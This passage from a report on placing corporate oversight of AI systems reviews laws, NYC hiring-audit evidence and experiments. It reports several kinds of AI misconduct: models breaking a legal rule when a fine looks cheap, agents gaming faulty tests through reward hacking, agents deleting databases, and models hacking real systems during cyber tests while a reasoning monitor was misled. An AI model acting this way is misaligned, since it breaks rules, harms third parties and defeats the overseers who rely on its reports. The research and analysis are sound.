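None of these laws and frameworks specifies which department must lead AI oversight. The table sorts their main requirements. It includes New York City's law on automated hiring tools because most of the inspection evidence comes from that law.

| Rule | Documents | Processes | Results | Who must be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Logs and notices | Human oversight, monitoring, suspension, incident reports | No limit on errors | Competent people with authority and support |
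| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations, three-year records | Human review on request | None of its own, though discrimination law still applies | A trained reviewer who can override the decision |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Published audit summary and notices | Yearly bias audit | Selection rates reported, with no pass mark | An independent outside auditor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policy, assessments, records | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | Objectives that the company sets | Whoever top management assigns |
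| NIST framework | Documented roles and risks | Testing, monitoring, shutdown procedures | Risk limits that the company sets | Executives, for decisions about risk |

Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. The EU's data protection law is more specific. It requires a data protection officer to report to the highest level of management and forbids the company to tell that officer how to do the job. For AI, the EU and Colorado instead require the overseer to have skill and authority. Neither requires independence, although the US bank model guidance expects all three of a reviewer. A company could satisfy either law with an overseer who works for the executive who bought the system.

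### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools in July 2023. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". An employer that uses a covered tool must get an audit every year, publish a summary on its website, and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

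The audit examines what the tool does, so it is more informative than a review of policies. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get its *impact ratio*. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although it might face a discrimination lawsuit.

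For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer as if looking for a job. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both.

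The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants. Still, Gerchick and colleagues found few audits in a later search. After hundreds of hours of work, they had located 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

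### Null compliance

The evidence does not support the conclusion that more than 90% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters rely on it. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and applicants cannot see how it decided.

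Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They list seven possible explanations, some lawful and some not. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit but have chosen not to publish it, or have posted it where nobody can find it. Or it may have sent applicants their notices by email. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

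Null compliance can arise whenever a company decides for itself whether a rule covers it and nobody else can check. California's new rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, could have a similar problem. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only where a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. A company can therefore exempt its system by adding a reviewer who meets these conditions, which might be an improvement. But a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the reviewer met them or simply approved whatever the system recommended.

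The audits that employers publish may also be more favorable than the ones they withhold. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense, because the maximum fines for a single violation total $547,500 a year, while the audit could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more.

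Even a published audit can miss large disparities. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. Suppose that in the earlier example another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected all of them. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the true impact ratio about 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues accounted for such missing data, they found that tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule. Some employers also published the same report as their software vendor. Such a report can combine data from many companies and so hide a problem at one of them.

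The yearly schedule is another weakness. If a vendor changes its tool a month after the audit, the employer can keep displaying the old results for eleven months. Some employers and auditors also replaced each audit with the next one at the same web address, so outsiders could not check whether the tool had become less fair unless someone had saved a copy of the earlier audit.

### Testing the enforcement

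The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 ineffective. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling it, much as Soltes had tested company hotlines. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls to the city's 311 line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

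The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and how the company had posted the results. These were not final rulings, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department generally didn't use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it.

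All 32 companies had published an audit, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers. The city found them through lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither the department nor the Comptroller could tell from their reviews how many employers should have published an audit but did not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The shortage of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying, because so many test calls were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools.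 It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

Demonstrations would be a real change, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge whether the law covers it. But if the department keeps waiting for complaints, it will rarely see the tools of employers that published nothing. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, so they can fix problems before those problems lead to enforcement. Such reviews could improve the audits, but they would also keep the worst findings confidential and give a company's legal department more say over who learns of them.

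### Judges, prosecutors and compliance structures

Judges in discrimination cases may be impressed by structures whose effect is in doubt, such as grievance procedures and antidiscrimination policies. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how judges treated such structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Some judges only mentioned the structures, some treated them as relevant to the outcome, and some deferred to them, inferring that the employer had been fair without examining whether the structures worked.

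Judges deferred more often over the period, as the theory of legal endogeneity predicts. They were most likely to defer when the people suing had little power, and when the claim depended on something a judge could not observe directly, such as an employer's motive. Claims about AI may be similarly hard to judge if the employer kept no record of how its system treated different groups. The study covers only disputes that ended in a written opinion, and it ends well before companies used modern AI. A judge who deferred to a grievance procedure may also have reached the right answer. Still, the trend gives companies a reason to build structures that look good in court.

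Under Colorado's AI law, compliance is no defense to a violation of any other law, so a lender that sent every notice on time could still be liable for discrimination. But the law does not stop the lender from describing its review procedure to a judge as a sign of good faith.

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* helps federal prosecutors decide how to treat a company accused of a crime. Prosecutors should ask whether the company's compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice. The September 2024 revision added questions about AI that a company with good policies but no testing would struggle to answer. Prosecutors should ask whether the company tests that its AI systems work as intended, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values.

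That question about speed is close to a legal version of behavioral tracking, but the guidance applies only once prosecutors are investigating a possible crime, and most AI errors are not crimes. The guidance includes questions about compliance staff's independence and access to the board, but it leaves companies free to choose their own structure. It also does not show how hard prosecutors press for answers. Krawiec's objection that outsiders have trouble telling a working program from an imitation applies to prosecutors as well as judges.

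### When self-regulation becomes real

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, investigated when a company's promise to police itself leads to better conduct. They studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to self-regulate under a federal program that rewards companies for finding and reporting their own violations, and the study examined whether those facilities then improved.

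Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can use a company's own wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Facilities chose whether to join the program, so those that joined without a threat may already have been more willing to change. Regulators could also inspect a factory and measure some of its pollution, which is easier than establishing how a recruiter uses a score.

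If the same pattern holds for AI, New York City and Colorado have created poor conditions for meaningful self-regulation. New York's department waits for complaints, which often do not come, and Colorado has budgeted for less than half of one employee's time. A few unannounced checks each year, in which inspectors ask to see a tool in use, might do more than a higher maximum fine that companies do not expect to pay.

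The newest American commitments come from six AI developers and suppliers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that they had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. It is too early to know what effect this will have. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Those standards could lead the auditors to test what the AI systems do, or only to confirm that the safety teams exist and file their reports.

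## Experiments and incidents that compare AI behavior with its paperwork

A company's file on an AI system it has approved might contain the system's written instructions, its test scores, a list of what it can access, a signed approval, and proof that employees took the required training. Experiments published in 2026 show how much a system's behavior can vary while most of such a file stays the same, and several incidents from the same year show what a file can leave out. An auditor who read only the file could therefore wrongly conclude that the company has the system under control. This research can show that paperwork misses bad behavior, but because none of it compares departments, it can't show that security, compliance or any other department would be better at catching it.

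### A rule in the instructions

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests the simplest way to make an AI system obey a law, which is to write the law into its instructions. The researchers set up twelve language models, ten of them openly downloadable plus Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, as a purchasing assistant in the internal chat of an invented company. The assistant's instructions included a note from the legal department about a state environmental rule on purchases over $1,000. An employee asked which of five vendors should supply printer toner. Two vendors held an environmental certificate and charged $5,200 and $5,800. The other three had no certificate, charged about $3,000 and delivered several days sooner. The researchers counted a recommendation as compliant if it was for a certified vendor, and they ran each combination of conditions 25 times per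 model.

When the note said that the law required certified vendors and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Anyone who read the instructions, or even tested a few purchases, would have had good reason to approve these models. The researchers then changed small details. When one version of the note added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%.

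The likely reason is that the fine made breaking the rule look cheaper than following it. Okamoto and colleagues put the chance of an unlikely audit at about one in five, which made the expected fine $480. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest alternative. They compare this with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centers, in which parents picked up their children late more often after a fine was introduced, because they treated it as a price.

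The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified vendor. The softer wording mentioned a regulation but did not say that certified vendors were required. In the urgent version, the employee added that certified vendors took too long to deliver.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Softer wording, no fine | Softer wording, small fine, urgent order | Same, plus an order to obey the law whatever the user asks |
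|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 9% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 0% | 8% |

Other pressures also had large effects. A board policy that put cost savings first lowered five models' compliance to between 0% and 4%. News that a different office had just paid a fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. An approval file would not show most of this, because employees send such messages after the approval.

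Across all the wordings and fines, without the added pressure, the researchers counted 10.5% to 56.5% of recommendations as violations, depending on the model. Those figures overstate how often the models broke the law. One of the three wordings described the rule as not mandatory, and the softer wording left its requirements unclear. The urgent request ruled out both certified vendors, so no listed vendor satisfied both the employee and the law. The researchers also left out answers that named no vendor, some of which may have sensibly referred the employee to the legal department. The clearest test is the plain command with a small fine, where five models never broke the rule and the worst broke it 66% of the time.

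Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted which models would comply, although twelve models are too few to rule out a modest link. The assistant's answers would have been more useful to an overseer. In 96% of the 6,743 noncompliant answers that the researchers classified, the assistant mentioned the rule, the audit or the fine and then recommended an uncertified vendor anyway, so searching the chat logs for those words would have found most of the violations. Mistral Small, one of the more compliant models, had the highest share of violations with no mention of the rule, at 7.4%, and such violations did not come mainly from the least compliant models.

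The study covers one rule in one simulated company, and with 25 runs, each result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Replacing the toner with safety equipment such as hard hats made little difference. Most of the models were ones a company might choose because they are cheap or can be run in-house, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

In the experiment, the risky sentence about the fine came from the legal department. A lawyer might add such a sentence for accuracy and see no need to test it, since the law has not changed. But for some models, that edit would change the assistant's behavior as much as a new model version might. Anyone who edits the instructions needs to have the tests rerun afterward.

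### A test score

A test score in an approval file is usually an average, which can hide how often a system fails a task it got right a moment earlier. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

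The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

Much of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. A 97% score can therefore be accurate and still mislead a company whose AI system must get several steps right for each customer.

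Single-success scores can also make very different models look alike. Kelly and colleagues compared twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. A buyer who saw only the first set of scores might reasonably pick the cheapest model.

These figures are not general error rates, because the researchers chose questions that models tend to get wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only system would probably make fewer mistakes. The exam also consists of single questions, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps.

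Longer tasks seem to produce even less consistent results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models each attempted about a hundred software engineering tasks five times. Of the 699 combinations of model and task, only 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned no credit on any run. Full credit is a demanding standard, but so few combinations were at either extreme that one success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed next time.

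A deployer can copy the design of Google's exam to test its own system. The clinic with the AI telephone assistant could write four descriptions of the same emergency, such as "chest pain", "a tight chest", "pressure on my chest" and "my chest hurts when I climb stairs". It would make several calls with each description and pass the assistant only if every call reached a nurse.

### Agents approved one at a time

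An AI agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each one beforehand.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that accepted only a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code tailored to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could respond honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned that wrong answer.

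Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which the system labeled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A company that approved these agents one at a time would test each one alone and accurately record on its form that it seldom cheated. But if 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one would cheat. If the automated check accepted that cheat, most of the other agents would probably copy it. The danger comes from the shared record and the acceptance rule, which a form about a single agent would not cover.

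The acceptance rule could cause cheating even before agents had anything to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, a third of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

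Code written without cheating always failed the faulty test, so the acceptance rate would rise as cheating spread. The team would appear to be improving to a manager whose ordinary reports gave only that rate.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. A warning from an honest agent was more effective if it came early. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

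The results varied greatly between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a deployer can't judge a model by its brand. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when Vaid gave the networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

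Every task was a programming problem with a test that honest work could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. How often such cheating starts in companies is unknown. The agents may have copied a cheat partly because it showed them a method that worked, and not only because its acceptance made it seem permissible. In either case, a company that tested its agents only separately would miss the copying.

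### Training records at a law firm

In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a federal bankruptcy judge for a motion that contained citations invented by AI. The firm's written safeguards were stricter than many companies'. According to its letter to the court in *In re Prince USA* (2026), lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified that they did. The training taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* reports that the office manual also required lawyers to check all AI-generated work independently before sending it outside the firm.

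The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's ordinary review of citations also missed the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related filings, some of which fixed human mistakes. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, noticed the errors first, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It is unclear which department at Sullivan & Cromwell was responsible for the AI policy.

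This is policy–practice decoupling, at least for this motion. It couldn't be detected from the training records, which could prove only that a lawyer had learned to check citations. A more useful record would list who looked up each case in the motion and when. The firm could test that record by having someone else look up a few of the same cases.

The policy may have prevented many other errors, so one bad filing does not show that it was useless. There is no public count of the firm's correct AI-assisted filings. The firm's opponents had a strong motive to check its citations, and anyone with a legal database could do so. The clinic's callers have no comparable way to check the advice its AI assistant gives them.

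### Access to live systems

An agent's access can turn an ordinary mistake into a disaster. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The company's founder made the incident public, and *IA elimina base de datos de una empresa en 9 segundos* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agent also deleted the backups. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

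Neither case is documented well enough to judge the company's oversight. It is unclear which department approved the agent's access, what the company's documents permitted, or which employee first noticed the loss. News coverage of such incidents focuses on the damage and may get basic facts wrong. Mallett, for example, says Anthropic operates Cursor, but a different company makes it.

A better-documented case comes from the AI developer Anthropic. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its written instructions, the model had no internet access, but in fact it did. In its first report on the incidents, in July, Anthropic attributed the error to a misunderstanding with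 the outside partner that had built the tests.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

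Anthropic found the incidents itself by searching its records, but the search had a weakness similar to that of the tests. Staff first examined about 141,000 transcripts from runs they believed could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, they found more runs with internet access that they had missed, and these included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Few deployers could search that many transcripts, but most have far fewer.

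Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The company has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. Researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the setting was real. It generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing the task and were reckless about causing harm.

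A model's written reasoning can therefore mislead whoever reviews it. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads such reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. Vaid also cites research in which models trained under a monitor learned to hide their intention to cheat. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block dangerous actions, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Reading explanations is still worthwhile, since the models in the purchasing experiment usually mentioned the rule they were breaking. But an overseer should also check what the agent did.

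The models in these tests were instructed to attack a target and ran without the safeguards Anthropic's products normally have. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, but this is its assessment of its own models. METR is conducting an independent investigation.

A deployer can make the same kind of mistake about access even if it runs no cybersecurity tests. Its approval form might list an agent as unable to open live customer records, even though someone widened the agent's permissions months ago. An employee could check by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to open a customer's record.

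## The possible placements compared

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly different departments notice a fault in the same AI system. Any comparison of placements therefore has to combine research on departments with inferences from the work they normally do. It also has to judge every department by the same criteria, because each looks best by the standards of its own specialty.

### Five criteria

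Three of the criteria, skill, independence and authority, come from bank regulators' idea of effective challenge. Access and rewards also matter, because even a skilled reviewer can't judge logs they don't receive, and few people look hard for faults if finding them means losing a bonus.

- **Access.** Can the overseers read the system's logs and send it test requests without permission from the team that runs it?
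- **Skill.** Can they choose a good test and recognize a wrong answer? This takes knowledge of both AI and the company's own rules.
- **Power.** Can they stop the system, or must they persuade someone else to do it?
- **Independence.** Do the people who profit from the system control the overseers' pay or budget?
- **Rewards.** Would finding a fault help their careers or hurt them?

Many companies seem unclear about who is responsible for their AI systems and how to shut them down. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and new technology. It found that 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports from the same poll that 39% did not know whether their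 organization had a documented process for shutting a system down. Some respondents may not need to know these things for their jobs, but companies would turn to people in these professions in an emergency.

### A refund agent that changes overnight

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to decide 200,000 refund requests a month. The agent's provider updates the model without changing its name, and the agent starts wrongly refusing 1,000 requests a month, or 0.5%. It refuses these customers, whose goods all arrived broken, because they sent no photograph, though the retailer's rules do not require one. The retailer's register of AI systems lists the agent's provider, purpose, owner and risk rating, and every entry is still correct after the update.

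The case is invented, but customer service systems have made similar mistakes. Fortune describes an Air Canada chatbot that told customers about a refund policy that didn't exist. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report, mentions an agent that granted unauthorized refunds to get good reviews. According to Digital Today, an executive at a software company told CNBC that small errors can build up because AI systems sometimes fail without obvious signs.

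The retailer could look for errors by reading a random sample of logs. With errors in 0.5% of logs, a sample of 50 has only about a 22% chance (1 − 0.995^50) of including at least one. A sample of 600 raises the chance to about 95%, but takes 30 hours to read at three minutes a log. If the retailer reads 50 logs a month, it has roughly an even chance of finding an error by its third check, after about 3,000 wrong refusals.

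These figures assume the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, the chance falls to about 12% with 50 logs and 78% with 600. A single error also doesn't prove the agent has changed. If 0.1% of decisions were already wrong before the update, 600 logs from that period would have had a 45% chance of containing an error.

A reviewer who knows the refund business could do much better by taking 50 logs from each common type of request, without having to guess which type is affected. If 10,000 of the monthly requests concern damaged goods, the agent is deciding one in ten of those wrongly, and the 50 logs from that group have a 99.5% chance of including an error.

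Counting refusals by type of request can also reveal the problem. Suppose the agent normally refuses 10% of requests overall and 10% of damaged-goods claims. After the update, its monthly refusals of damaged-goods claims double from 1,000 to 2,000, but its overall refusal rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%, which a manager could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

### How the seven placements compare

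The first table compares the placements on the five criteria. A dagger (†) marks a judgment that rests at least partly on a study, a survey, interviews or a law. The other judgments are inferences from what each department normally does.

| Placement | Access to logs and tests | Technical skill | Power to stop the system | Independence | Usual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Often good | Strong on attacks, weaker on wrong answers | Strong during an attack, unclear otherwise | Limited, since most CISOs report within IT † | Few breaches, fast response |
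| Compliance or legal | On request † | Usually low | Often weaker than it looks † | Moderate | Certificates, completed training † |
| Privacy | On request | Low to moderate | Mainly over personal data | Good where EU law protects the officer † | Completed assessments, few complaints |
| Risk with independent validation | Good | High, if the company hires validators | Good, if top executives support it | Good | Accurate models, small losses |
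| Engineering or product | Usually the best | High | Immediate | Poor † | Launches, growth, low costs † |
| Dedicated AI safety unit | Usually good | High | Often none † | Depends on its superior | Faults found, or visible activity |
| Split among three teams | Good in the operating team | Mixed | Good, if the company names who decides | Good outside the operating team | Different in each team |

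The second table applies the seven placements to the refund agent. All its entries are inferences, including the form of ceremonial compliance each placement seems most prone to.

| Placement | Who would draw the sample | Who would recognize the error | Who could halt the agent | Likely ceremonial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | A security analyst | Refund staff, if the analyst asks them | The CISO, by revoking the agent's login | Closed alerts and reports of staged break-ins |
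| Compliance or legal | An engineer, at compliance's request | A compliance officer who knows the refund terms | The compliance chief, often through another executive | Signed policies and training records |
| Privacy | An engineer, after removing names | Refund staff | Another executive, at the privacy chief's request | A privacy assessment that nobody reopens |
| Risk with independent validation | A validator | The validator, with a refund specialist | The risk chief | A yearly validation report and an unchanged risk rating |
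| Engineering or product | An engineer or product manager | Refund staff | The product manager | Passing test scores and charts of averages |
| Dedicated AI safety unit | One of its testers | The tester, using the written refund rules | The unit's head, if the company grants a veto | Published principles and tests that bind nobody |
| Split among three teams | Refund staff, and separately the risk department | Refund staff, with the risk department as a check | The refund manager, or the risk chief if the manager refuses | Three signatures on logs that nobody read |

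### Security

Security departments' main advantage is that they often watch systems as they run. Many collect logs around the clock and keep staff on call, so they could cut off the refund agent at three in the morning. The consulting firm Deloitte, which sells cybersecurity services, wants companies to monitor AI agents for odd use of tools, unusual access to data and changes in behavior. It also recommends rehearsing AI failures, and considers security departments well suited to this because many CISOs already run such exercises for cyberattacks. One CISO at a healthcare company told Deloitte that trying to prevent every compromise would make it hard to do business, so the aim is to notice one quickly and contain it. That approach suits AI systems because they can go wrong however much they are tested.

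However, the refund agent would probably not set off an ordinary security alarm, because it uses the same login, opens the same customer records and handles as many requests as before. An analyst could chart refusals of damaged-goods claims, but would need a reason to choose that figure out of hundreds. An analyst who read one of the refusals might not know that the retailer doesn't require a photograph. Security teams may also lack skill in AI. An IBM product manager writes in TechRadar's *Enterprises aren’t aligning AI governance and AI security. That’s a real problem* (2025) that security experts are generally not versed in AI, although this is an opinion and IBM sells AI governance tools.

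Deloitte itself does not want the CISO to become the "default owner of the business outcome". It would give each important AI use a business owner, a technical owner and someone to oversee its risks, with security helping to set the controls. This seems sensible. The CISO could revoke the agent's login in minutes, but the retailer's staff would then have to decide roughly 6,700 requests a day by hand. Whether a 0.5% error rate justifies that depends on the effects on customers and costs. A CISO who reports to the executive who bought the agent may be reluctant to raise the question.

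### Compliance or legal

A compliance or legal department usually has a recognized right to object and a route to the board. Under PwC's guidance for directors, for example, the audit committee is responsible for how the company oversees AI risk and governs its models, and a compliance chief may already report to that committee.

*Responsible AI Governance Starts With Ownership* (Kelley, 2026) recommends placing oversight of workplace AI in compliance, risk or legal. Kelley is a CISO at a company that sells AI security, so the recommendation gives the job to departments other than Kelley's own. For each use of AI, a small working group would name a decision owner before launch and agree on which events trigger intervention. Compliance and legal could halt or escalate decisions that affect workers' rights, or that nobody can adequately explain and audit. Security could do the same when it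 is unclear where the data came from or who has access. Kelley warns that vague triggers leave teams arguing about ownership during an incident.

Another advantage of compliance in the refund case is that its staff may know the refund terms and consumer law well enough to recognize a wrongful refusal that a security analyst would miss. But they have no reason to request the logs that would show one before the next scheduled review, because nothing in the register has changed. When they do request logs, an engineer has to draw the sample.

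One of Kelley's own examples points to the same difficulty. A scheduling system looked highly efficient on paper but gave certain groups of employees a disproportionate share of the less desirable shifts. Authority was useful there because a team from several departments had examined the system's output and discovered the problem.

Some evidence suggests that compliance departments are poorly placed to see what the AI does. In a small interview study, McCormack and colleagues described teams cut off from daily operations and bonuses tied to certificates. In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders, 11% considered legal, compliance and risk functions critical to achieving their objectives. That figure does not measure how much power those functions have, but it suggests that engineers may not think to consult them. A company could correct much of this by sending compliance a weekly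 error rate, which would give the department an outcome to track, as staff responsible for diversity programs had.

### Privacy

Privacy officers are used to questioning products before launch, and EU law protects the independence of a company's data protection officer. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Chief AI Officer Guidebook* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies, has that officer oversee privacy assessments, help decide how long to keep personal data, and respond to serious incidents. This work would help if the refund agent began to leak customers' addresses.

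They would do little about the wrongful refusals. The agent uses the same personal data for the same purpose after the update, so the privacy assessment is still accurate. A privacy office might make the errors harder to find, since it has good reasons to delete customer conversations quickly. If the retailer kept its logs for only a week, someone who reviewed them once a month would never see most of the decisions. Removing names from the logs and keeping the rest for longer could protect customers' privacy and still let the reviewer check the decisions.

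A privacy officer's influence may not reach the people who build products, so the retailer's engineers might not think to tell the privacy office about a change in the AI's refusals. Nobody has tested this with an AI system.

### Risk with independent validation

A validator's normal work is close to what the refund case requires. The validator would decide in advance how many logs to check, ask a refund specialist to mark the correct decisions, and compare error rates before and after the update. The validator gains nothing from lower refund costs. The studies that linked powerful risk departments to smaller bank losses did not test whether validators catch errors like these.

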